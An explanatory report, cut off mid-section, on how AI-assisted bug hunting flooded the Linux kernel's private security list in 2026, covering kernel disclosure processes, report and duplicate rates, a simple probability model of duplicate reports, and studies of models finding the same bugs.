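# AI-generated bug reports and the Linux kernel security list in 2026

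## How the Linux kernel receives and fixes security bugs

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and sits between a computer's hardware and its applications. It runs on servers, Android phones and many embedded devices. Every application on a machine depends on the kernel, so a bug there can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The kernel's developers keep a private email list for reports of such bugs. In 2026 people using AI tools sent that list so many reports, often about the same bugs, that Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and still leads its development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

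### Maintainers, patches and public email

In 2025, 5,221 developers from more than 375 employers worked on the kernel, according to Greg Kroah-Hartman's *Linux in the Land of LLMs*. The kernel took in 78,209 changes that year, nearly nine an hour. Nobody could check all of them alone, so the developers divide the code into subsystems, such as networking, memory management and video devices. Most subsystems have a maintainer, a developer who decides which changes to that code go forward.

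Each maintainer keeps a separate copy of the kernel source, known as a tree, and collects accepted changes there. Torvalds then pulls those changes into the main copy, the mainline. Only he can do this, but he mostly relies on the maintainers' judgement. Of the more than 9,500 changes in version 2.6.38, he picked only 112 himself, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. Some maintainers in turn rely on others below them, forming what kernel developers call a chain of trust. The networking tree, for instance, takes in changes from separate trees for wireless networking and network drivers.

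Developers submit changes as patches, plain-text emails that give a short explanation followed by the lines to remove and add. Willy Tarreau, a member of the kernel's security team, wrote one such patch, *Documentation: minor updates to the security contacts* (2026), to correct the guide to reporting security bugs. It replaced a promise that the team would "develop and release a fix" with a more modest one, that it would "assist developers working on a fix". He sent the patch to Kroah-Hartman and copied three other developers and three public mailing lists, where anyone could read it and reply line by line.

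The main public mailing list, linux-kernel, can carry 500 messages a day. But working in public lets many people see a change before it is merged, and the kernel's developers think this produces better fixes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* argues that a few people talking in private may overlook a legitimate use that their fix breaks, and that they have less capacity to test the fix. So the developers want most bugs handled in public, including many that look at first like security problems.

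### An ordinary bug, from report to update

Most people get Linux from a distribution, a packaged operating system built on the kernel, such as Ubuntu or Debian. Debian issued a kernel update at the end of July 2026, and Debian's *Accepted linux 6.12.100-1 (source) into stable-security* (2026) lists its contents. One entry concerns an ordinary bug that is a fair example of the usual route for a fix. The kernel's SMB server, which shares files over a network, had required delete access to create links that did not replace anything.

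Someone who runs into a bug like this looks up the SMB server in a file named MAINTAINERS, which lists who is responsible for each part of the code, and writes to those people and their public mailing list. The reporter or another developer then posts a patch. Reviewers raise objections, and the author posts a revised version. Most maintainers have day jobs, so a good patch can sit unanswered for a while, and the standard advice is to keep sending it. When the maintainer is satisfied, the patch goes into the subsystem's tree and then into linux-next, a trial combination of everyone's pending work, where testers can catch conflicts between different groups' changes.

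A new version of the kernel comes out every eight or nine weeks. Each cycle opens with a merge window of about two weeks, when Torvalds takes in new features and other large changes at a rate approaching 1,000 patches a day. He closes the window by publishing the first release candidate, a test version with a name like 7.1-rc1, then another about once a week until he judges the kernel ready. In those weeks he accepts little except fixes. A feature that misses the window has to wait for the next cycle, but a bug fix can go in at almost any time and appear in the next weekly candidate.

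Users also don't have to wait for the finished version. Once a fix is in the mainline, the stable team, Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin, can copy it into kernels that people already run. *Linux Kernel Security Demystified* (Kroah-Hartman, 2023) gives the rules: apart from small additions to support new hardware, a patch must fix a bug, be under 100 lines and already be in Torvalds's tree. These patches are released in small numbered updates. The SMB fix was in 6.12.97 and Debian's package was numbered 6.12.100, so Debian's users received several updates together once they installed the package.

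In Debian's list, the entry after the SMB fix has a CVE number, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. By design, the two fixes arrived in the same package by the same route. In a 2008 email that Kroah-Hartman reproduces in his slides, Torvalds refused to label security fixes, arguing that labels would lead people to treat every unlabelled fix as less important.

### A security bug reported in private

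The Linux kernel has a private list for urgent security bugs, security@kernel.org (the security list, from here on). Urgent bugs are ones that an attacker can easily exploit on a correctly configured system and that threaten many users. In January 2005 a user named Steve Bergman asked on the linux-kernel list how to report a security bug. He wrote that some people seemed to think the procedure was to email Torvalds and release an exploit if he did not answer quickly. Two months later the developer Chris Wright posted a patch adding a security contact and a page of instructions.

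*Kroah-Hartman: Linux kernel security work* (2026), a summary by the news site LWN.net, describes the security list's members as "a handful of core kernel developers" from different major subsystems. They serve as individuals and may not tell anyone else, including their employers, about an issue on the list until the developers have resolved it. There is no real application process. If the team keeps bringing in the same developer to deal with reports, it eventually adds that person to the list to save time.

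Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the networking code that lets any user of a machine take control of it. She emails the security list a description and a reproducer, which is code or steps that others can use to trigger the bug and confirm it. A member of the team works out which source file is at fault and runs a script, get_maintainer.pl, that looks up the file's path in MAINTAINERS and prints the names of the people responsible for it. The team member then forwards the report to these maintainers and copies them on a reply to the researcher.

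This sorting and forwarding doesn't take much skill, but in April 2026 Tarreau estimated that it made up 80% of the team's work, and called it "a huge and unneeded overhead". He made the estimate while proposing instructions that would let reporters run the script themselves. The guide now tells reporters to write directly to the maintainers, and to copy in the security list if they are new to the process or the message has no more than two recipients.

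The maintainers then write a fix or improve the researcher's, while the security team helps and, if necessary, brings in other people it trusts. In a January 2026 comment on LWN.net, *Nice post!*, Tarreau wrote that maintainers respond quickly every time and give these reports top priority, even when the bug turns out to be minor. He is an insider praising his colleagues, and he wrote this before the worst of the 2026 overload, but his comment suggests that the slow step was forwarding the reports, not the maintainers' response.

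In a public argument in May 2026, Emily Shepherd criticised how widely this process shares security reports, pointing out that most organisations share them strictly on a need-to-know basis. She proposed sending every report only to the security team, which would then decide whom to involve. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Re: Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, answered that users already trust the maintainers with the code, and that leaving all the work to "a tiny group of people" would not scale and would make security worse. He also asked whether anything was actually leaking under the current process. His point about scale looks hard to answer, because the team was already spending so much of its time forwarding email.

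The team's job ends when the fix reaches Torvalds's tree. The team makes no announcement, as Kroah-Hartman had explained, and has worked this way for almost all of its existence. The fix then goes from his tree through release candidates, stable updates and distributions, as the SMB fix did.

### How long a fix can stay secret

Companies sometimes want time to prepare before a fix becomes public. The kernel's rules allow only a short embargo, which is an agreed period of secrecy. Once a sound fix exists, the release process begins, and the reporter or an affected party can ask for a delay of up to 7 calendar days. In exceptional cases, this can be extended to 14 days if those involved agree that the bug is critical enough to need more time. The only valid reasons for a delay are testing and large rollouts that need coordination. If a bug is already public, its fix is not delayed.

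The time spent writing the fix does not count towards the limit. If a report arrives on 1 June and a fix is ready on 15 June, the developers can hold the fix until 22 June, or in an exceptional case until 29 June, which would keep the bug secret for four weeks. The emails about the bug stay confidential permanently.

### The other lists, and the CVE team

The security list is easy to confuse with three other channels that handle kernel vulnerabilities.

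| Channel | Who reads it | What it is for | Limit on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security list | A handful of kernel developers | Getting a bug fixed and the fix merged | 7 days, exceptionally 14, from the start of the release process |
| linux-distros | Security contacts at about twenty distributions | Giving distributions time to prepare updates | 14 days from the first message |
| oss-security | Anyone | Telling the public about vulnerabilities | None, since everything on it is public |
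| CVE team | A separate group of kernel volunteers | Assigning identifiers, normally to released fixes | Does not set embargoes |

The two private lists follow different timelines, which causes friction. Under the policy in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, someone with a kernel bug must tell the kernel security team and wait for a fix before writing to linux-distros, whose members include Debian, Red Hat, SUSE and Ubuntu. The 14-day secrecy period starts with the message to linux-distros, whatever state the fix is in. When the secrecy ends, the reporter must post the details to oss-security.

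On 26 February 2026, linux-distros received a report of several vulnerabilities in AppArmor, a part of the kernel that restricts what individual programs can do. Publication was planned for 3 March, when the patches were due in Torvalds's tree, but was postponed to 10 March and then again. The details reached oss-security on 12 March, after 14.15 days by Openwall's record, slightly longer than the list allows.

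Kroah-Hartman would prefer that nobody used linux-distros, which he says "only causes more problems than it is worth". The security team will not warn distributions itself either. After the finders of Copy Fail, a kernel vulnerability, published a working exploit in the spring of 2026, Openwall's Solar Designer asked for about a week's notice before the public disclosure of the most serious bugs. Kroah-Hartman (2026) refused in *Re: CVE-2026-31431: CopyFail*. He wrote that the team is not allowed to notify anyone ahead of time because it would then have to tell everyone about everything, and that this was the only policy the legal and governmental agencies concerned had accepted. As a result, distributions may learn how serious a bug is at the same time as attackers, unless the reporter chooses to warn them.

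The CVE team goes through fixes as they enter stable kernels and assigns a CVE number to any that might matter for security, usually about a month after the fix appears in a public release. Anyone who wants a number sooner can ask for one. The team errs heavily on the side of inclusion because, as the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains, almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable. A kernel CVE is therefore weak evidence that a bug is dangerous. The team assigned about 100 numbers a week in 2025, which made the kernel project the largest source of CVEs in the world, according to LWN.net's *Kroah-Hartman: Linux CVEs, more than you ever wanted to know*. It does not coordinate with the security team, although Kroah-Hartman belongs to both, as his speaker's biography for *LLMs and the kernel security process* records.

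### Few readers, and no view of other reports

The kernel has thousands of developers, but only a handful of volunteers read the security list. A report sent only there waits until one of them opens it, understands it and passes it on. This mattered in 2026 because the number of readers does not grow with the number of reports. The team has since looked for help, and Kroah-Hartman's 2026 slides include funding for a full-time developer to work on the list among the changes the team has made.

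Reporters also cannot see what anyone else has sent to the security list. If two people find the same bug a day apart, the second can search a public list's archive, find the first report and perhaps a patch, and drop the matter or add something useful. On the security list the second person has nothing to search, so they send another report. Only someone who has seen both reports can connect them, and somebody then has to write back. Connecting them may take careful reading, since two people can describe the same bug by quite different symptoms.

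Once the fix is in the mainline, a reporter can find it by checking the latest code. Many do not check, and a significant part of the reports that reach the team concern bugs that developers have already fixed. Before the merge, even a careful reporter has no way to know about the fix. A second discovery in so short a time used to be unlikely, but Kroah-Hartman has described different groups, all using AI, reporting the same kernel bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

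## What Torvalds said in May 2026 and how many reports were arriving

Torvalds complained about the security list in a routine weekly message on Sunday 17 May 2026, which announced a new test kernel, 7.1-rc4. After the usual summary of changes, he drew attention to some new documentation and explained why the kernel needed it. About three hours later, the technology news site The Register covered that part of the message in *Linus Torvalds says AI-powered bug hunters have made Linux security mailing list* (Sharwood, 2026).

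### The message of 17 May

Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.1-rc4*, wrote that a "continued flood of AI reports" had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He wrote that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, which caused "enormous duplication". He said people on the list were spending all their time passing reports on to the right developers, or telling reporters that a fix had gone in a week or a month earlier and showing them where developers had discussed it openly. He called this work "entirely pointless churn".

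"All their time" is probably an exaggeration, but not a large one, since Tarreau estimated that sorting and forwarding took 80% of it. Hardly any of that work improves the kernel. Telling someone that a fix already exists, for instance, doesn't change the code. Torvalds wasn't complaining that the reports were false, since a bug that developers fixed a month ago was still a real bug.

Torvalds had been moving towards this position for at least eleven days. On 6 May he returned to a discussion of Tarreau's documentation patches after spending a week clearing what he called "the disaster that is my inbox", which he admitted might be influencing him. The people who dealt with the list every day were coming to much the same view. Tarreau replied that the number of duplicates had "exploded", with up to three reports of the same issue within two days. On 8 May Kroah-Hartman wrote that he would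 "violently agree" with Torvalds. Tarreau added that reading the list felt like "taking a shower under the niagara falls", and that the team sometimes told reporters to shorten a message and resend it because it was too long to read.

"AI tools are great, but only if they actually help," Torvalds wrote in his 17 May message. He asked people who wanted to add value to read the documentation, write a patch as well as a report, and contribute something beyond what the AI had produced. He did not want "drive-by" reporters who "send a random report with no real understanding". He also argued that AI-found bugs are hardly secret, so handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. The documentation, which Torvalds thought might be "a bit less blunt than I am", came from Tarreau. LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* reports that Tarreau's patches define a security bug and describe responsible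 ways to look for bugs with AI.

The patch may be the easier part of that request, since Kroah-Hartman had remarked on 8 May that AI tools can provide a fix "very easily". One reader, commenting under GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026), predicted that most of these reporters would just have an AI write the patch too and send it in without understanding the problem or the code, but hoped the extra step would at least reduce the number of reports. If the prediction is right, maintainers can learn little from a patch about whether the reporter understands the bug, and they have to check the patch as well as the report.

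### From a few reports a week to several a day

Torvalds gave no figures. The best ones come from a comment headed "Significant raise of reports", which Tarreau posted on LWN.net no later than 31 March 2026. He was responding to an LWN item about a blog post, both titled *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. The post argued that open-source developers had been right to complain about worthless AI reports for the previous 18 months, but that newer models were finding real vulnerabilities. It asked whether projects could keep up with a steady supply of serious ones.

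Tarreau described what was already happening on the security list, and Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reposted the main passage on 3 April. The passage gives rough rates of incoming reports for three periods.

| Period | Reports to the security list | Tarreau's description |
|---|---|---|
| About two years earlier | 2 to 3 a week | The starting point |
| The past year | Probably 10 a week | The increase was all "AI slop", meaning worthless AI output |
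| Since the start of 2026 | 5 to 10 a day | Mostly correct, with duplicates every day |

Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, about 12 to 35 times the earlier rate of 2 to 3 a week. This assumes that reports arrive at the same rate all week. If almost none arrive at weekends, the new rate is about 8 to 25 times the earlier one. Compared with the ten a week of the past year, 35 to 70 is 3.5 to 7 times as many.

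Tarreau's figures, including the 12 and the 35, are rough estimates, and his comment is full of words like "maybe" and "probably". He counted reports, so a bug that two people reported counted twice. He did not say how many of the new reports came from people using AI, or how many emails and hours each report took. The increase is so large that errors in the estimates hardly matter to the main point.

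The count also covers only one list, so it leaves out reports sent straight to a maintainer without copying in the security team. When Tarreau wrote his comment, the kernel's guide instructed reporters to copy in the team every time. His patch from the following month, archived on the patch-tracking site Patchew, removed that instruction. A lower count after that change would not necessarily mean that the kernel as a whole was receiving fewer reports. The work was also spread unevenly among maintainers. The abstract of Kroah-Hartman's talk on the security process describes networking as the subsystem "taking the brunt" of the flood.

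Tarreau's figures for duplicates are vaguer. In March he said the team was seeing them daily, which had never happened before. In his 8 May email he said there had been about one a day over the previous week, and that some bugs had up to two duplicates. If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, duplicates made up about 10–20% of the total, which is a heavy burden but less than "enormous duplication" might suggest. However, Torvalds was also complaining about reports of bugs that developers had fixed weeks before, and Tarreau may not have counted those.

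### From hallucinated bugs to real ones

A year earlier, the team's problem with AI-generated reports was that they were false. In 2025 Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh on the kernel developers' social network, joked that it had been "0 days" since someone last sent the security team an "AI-hallucinated" report, meaning one about a bug that does not exist. He put the average at about one a week, which he thought was probably not bad compared with other projects. One person replied that this seemed very manageable. LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025) repeated the joke and the average but omitted the next part of the post, where Kroah-Hartman said that an AI tool had also recently found a real security bug, and that the people who reported it had checked it first and provided a patch. These steps were much of what Torvalds would ask of everyone in 2026.

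Kroah-Hartman's figure of one hallucinated report a week is hard to reconcile with Tarreau's account of the same period. If the list went from two or three reports a week to about ten, and AI slop was the only difference, slop accounted for seven or eight a week. Kroah-Hartman may have been writing before most of the rise, or he may have counted only reports of bugs that did not exist, while Tarreau's "slop" also included reports that were merely useless. In either case, the team received few enough of them to joke about.

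Vaughan-Nichols (2026) interviewed Kroah-Hartman at KubeCon Europe, a software conference, for *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore*, which The Register published on 26 March. Kroah-Hartman said that months earlier the team had been getting reports that were "obviously wrong or low quality", which "didn't really worry us". About a month before the interview, he said, "the world switched", and real reports began to arrive at every open-source project. According to Briefly, a site that excerpts news stories, he said that nobody seemed to know the cause, and that either many of the tools had improved or more people had started looking.

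Tarreau recalls the number of reports rising from the start of the year, while Kroah-Hartman recalls their quality improving around late February. Both could be right if the volume rose first, but neither published a month-by-month record. They agree on the direction of the change, as did the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He wrote in a thread started by hanno (2026) that his project was also seeing "lots of accurate finds reported with AI tools".

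Tarreau used the word "correct" and did not give a percentage. A correct report describes a real bug, but the bug may have nothing to do with security. According to the new kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most of the bugs reported through the security team were "just regular bugs". So most of the reports could have been correct even if most were sent to the wrong list.

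In the March interview, Kroah-Hartman said of the increase in reports, "For the kernel, we can handle it," because the kernel has a large and widely distributed team, but he added that the increase was not slowing down. Less than eight weeks later, Torvalds called the security list almost unmanageable. The two statements differ partly because Kroah-Hartman was talking about the whole project and Torvalds about one small list, but the flood of reports had also got worse. By 8 May, Kroah-Hartman was writing that the team had seen so many duplicates over the past two months that "it's not funny".

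### Why correct reports can be more work than false ones

One developer can quickly dismiss an obviously false report, such as one describing a function that the kernel doesn't contain, by checking the code. A correct report takes more work because the maintainers have to confirm the bug, judge how serious it is and get a fix merged. Tarreau wrote in March that the team had already needed to bring in more maintainers to help.

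As an invented example, suppose a false report takes ten minutes of work and a correct one takes two hours, shared among several people. Ten reports a week, two of them correct, would then take a little over five hours. Fifty reports a week, forty of them correct, would take nearly 82 hours, which is about fifteen times as much work for five times as many reports.

When most AI reports were plainly nonsense, an experienced reader on the team could skim a suspicious one and move on. Once most are correct, skimming is dangerous because a skipped report may describe a hole that attackers can use. Duplicates need the same careful reading, but they don't help the kernel unless they add something new.

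This doesn't hold for every report. A plausible false report can take hours because a developer has to establish that the bug doesn't exist, while a correct report with a good patch may take very little time. The worst correct reports are the badly written ones, because a maintainer has to work out what the real bug is from a poor description. In the patch that added rules for AI-assisted reports, Tarreau acknowledged that AI tools can find valid issues but complained that reports nobody has checked by hand often lack context, speculate about the bug's impact and contain unnecessary formatting.

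Correct reports at least let developers fix bugs. Tarreau suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones, and hoped that the kernel was "purging a long backlog". If so, the number of reports should eventually fall as the old bugs run out. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, replied that this would work only if developers examined new code just as closely before merging it. Otherwise new bugs would keep replacing the old ones.

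In the longer extract in Elektrine's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, Tarreau predicted "a huge mess that might last for a few years", after which software would end up much better. He expected it to be roughly as reliable as it was before 2000, when companies shipped programs on disks and had to test them thoroughly because updates were hard to distribute. He also thought that developers who release software and then neglect it would have to start maintaining it properly or stop promoting it, because every program was becoming a target.

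### Torvalds on stage in Minneapolis

Three days after the 7.1-rc4 message, on Wednesday 20 May, Torvalds discussed AI before an audience at Open Source Summit North America in Minneapolis. He spoke with Dirk Hohndel, formerly VMware's chief open source officer, in a half-hour session scheduled for that morning (Open Source Summit North America, 2026). *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that it was their 30th such conversation.

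Hohndel then asked how the kernel was doing. Torvalds said that for years his answer had been that everything was running smoothly, but about six months earlier "things changed". The last two kernel releases had about 20% more commits, or accepted changes, than the project had seen for many years. At first he thought companies were hurrying to get code into version 7.0, because something similar had happened with 6.0, but that doesn't explain why the next version was large too. In LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026), he says he suspects the same pattern is continuing, "probably due to AI tooling". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that in November, with version 7.4 in testing, he was wondering whether the flood of patches had peaked.

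A 20% rise in commits is proportionally much smaller than the increase in security reports, which was 12-fold or more. The rise in commits would add about 15,600 changes a year to the 2025 total of 78,209, but many maintainers share that work, while only the security list's few readers handle its reports.

The news site Techstrong reports in *Open source makes bugs shallow Linus Torvalds says AI makes them public* that, according to Torvalds, people who find a bug with AI sometimes react first by sending it to the security list, in case it has security implications. He also warned people against publicising serious flaws to get attention before developers have a chance to fix them.

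Torvalds nevertheless said, "I think finding bugs is great," arguing that the real problem is the bugs nobody has found. Techstrong sums up his view as "short-term pain" that ends with more bugs fixed. He also warned that maintainers would burn out if projects managed the influx badly. The kernel has about 1,000 maintainers and tools to help sort reports and review patches, and Kroah-Hartman had cited the size of its team as a reason it could cope. In a project with one or two maintainers, they could burn out much sooner.

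Torvalds described his relationship with AI as "love-hate". He liked the technology and found the tools useful, but said they were causing "social pain points", partly because people had to change how they work. In a July message to the Linux media mailing list, which Willison (2026) reposted, he wrote that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who objected could develop their own copy of the code or leave. He acknowledged that AI's usefulness might not have been clear even a year earlier, but said it was "no longer in question".

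On stage Torvalds compared AI to the compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. Compilers also made programmers many times more productive, but programmers still had to understand what they were building. He said it made him angry to hear people boast that AI writes 99% of their code, when compilers write 100% of it. He thought AI was fine for a throwaway program, but that people who write serious software have to be ready to maintain it for 35 years.

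People who send a report and disappear leave that work to others. The kernel's developers try to push obvious drive-by reports down the queue, including those whose senders won't answer questions. Maintainers may need to ask which kernel version the reporter tested, or whether a proposed fix works on the reporter's machine. The kernel's guide already allowed the security team to abandon a report if its sender did not respond promptly or could not discuss the findings.

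## Why people using the same AI tools report the same bugs

The security list receives duplicate reports mainly because people using AI tools often find the same bugs and cannot see one another's reports.

### How separate searches reach the same bug

Duplicate reports are more likely because anyone can download the kernel's source code and people concentrate on certain parts of it, networking above all. But public code alone can't explain why daily duplicates appeared only in 2026, because the code was just as public in earlier years, when people searched it by hand or with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash.

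The bigger change is that people now search with AI. Two people who read a long file by hand may notice different things, depending on the bugs each has seen before. If they give the file to the same AI model, the same training shapes both results, which differ only because of the prompts and randomness in the model's output. Different models may also lead people to the same bugs. In the comment that Willison reposted, Tarreau wrote that the duplicates came from people using "(possibly slightly) different tools". Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, also wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports now get "very detailed duplicates" of a kind he thinks people could not have written unaided. He adds that reporters rarely mention which model they used, so nobody can work out how many duplicates come from any one model.

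Many prompts are also similar. An example in Kroah-Hartman's slides on the security process tells the model that it is playing in a CTF, a hacking contest, and asks it to find a vulnerability and write up the most serious one. Nothing in the prompt reflects what the user knows about the kernel. Asking for only the most serious bug probably narrows the results further, because a model that could find ten bugs in a file will tend to give everyone the same one or two. The slides also link to a public collection of prompts for reviewing kernel code. Good shared prompts help more people find real bugs, but also lead them to the same ones.

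When a better model is released, many people can start these searches at once. From that day, all its users can find bugs that were too hard for the previous model, and they are likely to find the easiest ones first. This would explain why duplicates arrive so close together, but there is little evidence for it. Kroah-Hartman did not know what had caused the sudden change he noticed in early 2026.

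People can keep finding a bug until developers merge a fix, so more duplicate reports arrive when people search around the same time. Suppose six people are going to find a certain bug, and the fix is merged five days after the first report. If their searches are spread evenly over two months, about half a duplicate arrives before the merge, on average. People who search the latest code after that won't find the bug. If all six search in the same week, about four duplicates arrive before the merge.

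### What the private list adds

Reporters can't see each other's private messages, so people who find the same bug each report it. If six people find a bug and report it privately, the team gets six reports. If they use a public list instead, and four of the later five find the first report before sending their own, the developers get two.

Making reports public would not prevent every duplicate. Two people who find the same bug on the same morning may both write it up before either can see the other's report. Many people also don't check for earlier reports, as the reports of already-fixed bugs show.

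Developers' own findings can also be hidden from reporters. In *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of several programs that run the internet's domain name system describe the same flood of reports. By 20 May, the developers of BIND, one of these programs, had sorted through 130 outside reports and had 20 more to go, with another 500 findings of their own waiting. An outsider who reports one of those 500 bugs can't know that it is already in the queue.

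### A simple model of duplicate reports

Some arithmetic shows how much duplication depends on how easy a bug is to find. Suppose N people search the same code independently, and each has the same probability p of finding and reporting a particular bug. On average, that bug will attract Np reports. The chance that everyone misses it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Dividing the average number of reports by that chance gives the expected number of reports for each bug that someone finds:

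Np / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The table uses 20 people. Its inputs are illustrative and are not estimates for the kernel.

| Each person's chance of finding the bug | Chance that anyone finds it | Expected reports per bug found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 99.9% | 6.0 |

If 20 people each have a 1% chance of finding a given bug, they will miss most bugs, and usually only one person will find each of the others. If they each have a 30% chance, they will find nearly every bug, and on average six people will report each one. Better tools can therefore produce many more duplicates without any new users. Adding users also increases duplicates. With a 1% chance each, 200 people would send about 2.3 reports per bug found.

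If one person finds a bug with a certain model, it is probably a bug that the model is good at finding, so other users of that model are more likely to find it too. The formula assumes that people find bugs independently, which is wrong when they use the same tools.

Suppose 20 people search code that contains 100 bugs, and each person has a 3% chance of finding each bug. They will send about 60 reports covering 46 bugs, or 1.3 reports per bug found. Now suppose they share a tool that gives each person a 30% chance of finding each of ten bugs and none of finding the other 90. The average chance is still 3% and the group still sends about 60 reports, but they cover only ten bugs, with about six reports for each. If all 20 searches always give identical results, every bug found gets 20 reports.

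### Rediscovery before AI tools

Long before AI tools could find many vulnerabilities, researchers were studying how often different people find the same one. This mattered to governments because an intelligence agency that keeps a vulnerability secret to use it is betting that nobody else will find it soon.

Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often people independently find the same vulnerability. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 privately held exploits for secret vulnerabilities, covering 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris at Harvard used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android. They estimated that 15–20% had at least two independent discoverers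 within a year. For Android alone, they estimated 13.9% within 60 days.

The studies' results differ partly because of the data each used. Ablon and Bogart studied exploits from specialists who may have chosen bugs that others were unlikely to find, and their data would not include an outsider who found one of those bugs and kept quiet. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products in which many people were looking for bugs and reporting them, which is closer to the kernel's situation.

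Tarreau's rough figures of one duplicate and five to ten reports a day imply that 11–25% of the bugs were reported twice, if each duplicate concerned a different bug. Many of the second reports came within days of the first. The Android figure, spread evenly over the 60 days, is less than 2% a week. So the kernel's rate looks several times higher than the highest of these older figures. The comparison is loose, because it compares one developer's impressions of one week with years of records, and it can't separate the effect of better tools from that of more people searching.

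### Models that find and miss the same bugs

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different models find the same bugs. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and they started with 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects, including curl and OpenSSL. They gave ten fairly cheap models the files containing each bug, without a description of it, and ran each model four times. A stronger model then checked the results, and a finding counted only if it matched the original bug's location, cause, conditions for attack and effect.

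When the models also received an AI-written briefing on the code, the best found 65 of the 95 bugs over its four runs and the worst found 38. All ten models found the same 21 bugs, and none found another 11. If every bug had been equally easy to find and the models' successes had been independent, one would expect fewer than one bug in each group. The results look much more like the example in which all the reports describe a few easy bugs.

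Much of this overlap comes from differences in how hard the bugs are to find. Of the 21 that every model found, 18 were in programs written in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common on websites. Most of the kernel is in C, and nine of the 11 bugs that every model missed were in C programs. The median model found 31% of the C bugs, close to the 30% in the table above. But these models were given the right files and four attempts each. Someone searching the whole kernel would have a much lower chance of finding any particular bug.

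Two people using the same model and prompt can easily find different bugs. In 62% of the cases where a model found a bug at all, it did so in only some of its four runs, although the instructions were identical. Still, repeated runs succeeded or failed together more often than they would have if their results were independent.

One run of each of the four best models found 68 bugs on average, only slightly more than the 65 found by four runs of the best model. The other three models were individually weaker, so variety helped somewhat, but people who choose different models will evidently still find many of the same bugs.

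Studies outside security have found that models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If this holds for bug finding, better models won't necessarily make people's reports more varied.

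*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from reading C code, and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once, so these figures don't show how many duplicate reports the kernel will receive. They do make it more plausible that people who switch to another company's model will often find the same bugs.

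### "Often on the same day"

Tarreau added a rule to the kernel's guide that reporters should treat AI-found bugs as public. The guide bases this on the security team's experience that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", but includes no figures.

Other people who handle reports have had similar experiences. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked the oss-security list whether secrecy still made sense for AI-found bugs. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that his team was seeing several independent groups report the same issue while it was still under embargo. Kroah-Hartman said the same of the kernel. These accounts come from separate projects, so the duplicates are unlikely to be a quirk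 of one mailing list.

Tarreau's figure of one duplicate a day is the closest thing to a published count, and it suggests that most bugs on the list had only one reporter. "Systematically" is therefore probably too strong for the kernel, as is Torvalds's warning, quoted by Slashdot, that if you found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too". Going by reports alone, the chance that somebody else had found the same bug was about one in four at best.

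Reports leave out people who found a bug and told nobody, including attackers, who have good reason to keep quiet. They also leave out people who would have found it a week later if developers hadn't fixed it. The number of finders must be higher than the number of reporters, but nobody knows by how much. The team's experience is good evidence that someone else may well have found any given AI-found bug, but much weaker evidence that someone nearly always has.

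One participant in the oss-security discussion thought people were "overclaiming this". ROI AI, a company that looks for bugs with AI, wrote that it had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, one of Stanley's projects, and that Stanley had not called any of them duplicates. The company has an interest in the answer, and a dozen reports are too few to show much about the duplicate rate. If 10% of reports were duplicates, a set of twelve would contain none about 28% of the time. At 20%, that would happen about 7% of the time.

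ROI AI also argued that duplicates help developers decide what to fix first. This fits the model above, where a bug with six reports is probably much easier to find than a bug with one, so an attacker is more likely to have found it already. The security team learns this only if somebody recognises that the six reports describe the same bug.

### Bugs that others are unlikely to find

Some AI-found bugs may have only one finder. Greg Dahlman, replying to Stanley, made the distinction that anyone could repeat a search run with a small model on a Mac Mini, but very few could repeat one that cost an AI company such as Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars.

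David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested whether other models could rediscover bugs linked to Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that Mythos had found serious bugs in several widely used systems. David and Gervais chose six bugs that they could link to Mythos from public records, including one in the kernel, and gave three other models the right files and three attempts at each bug.

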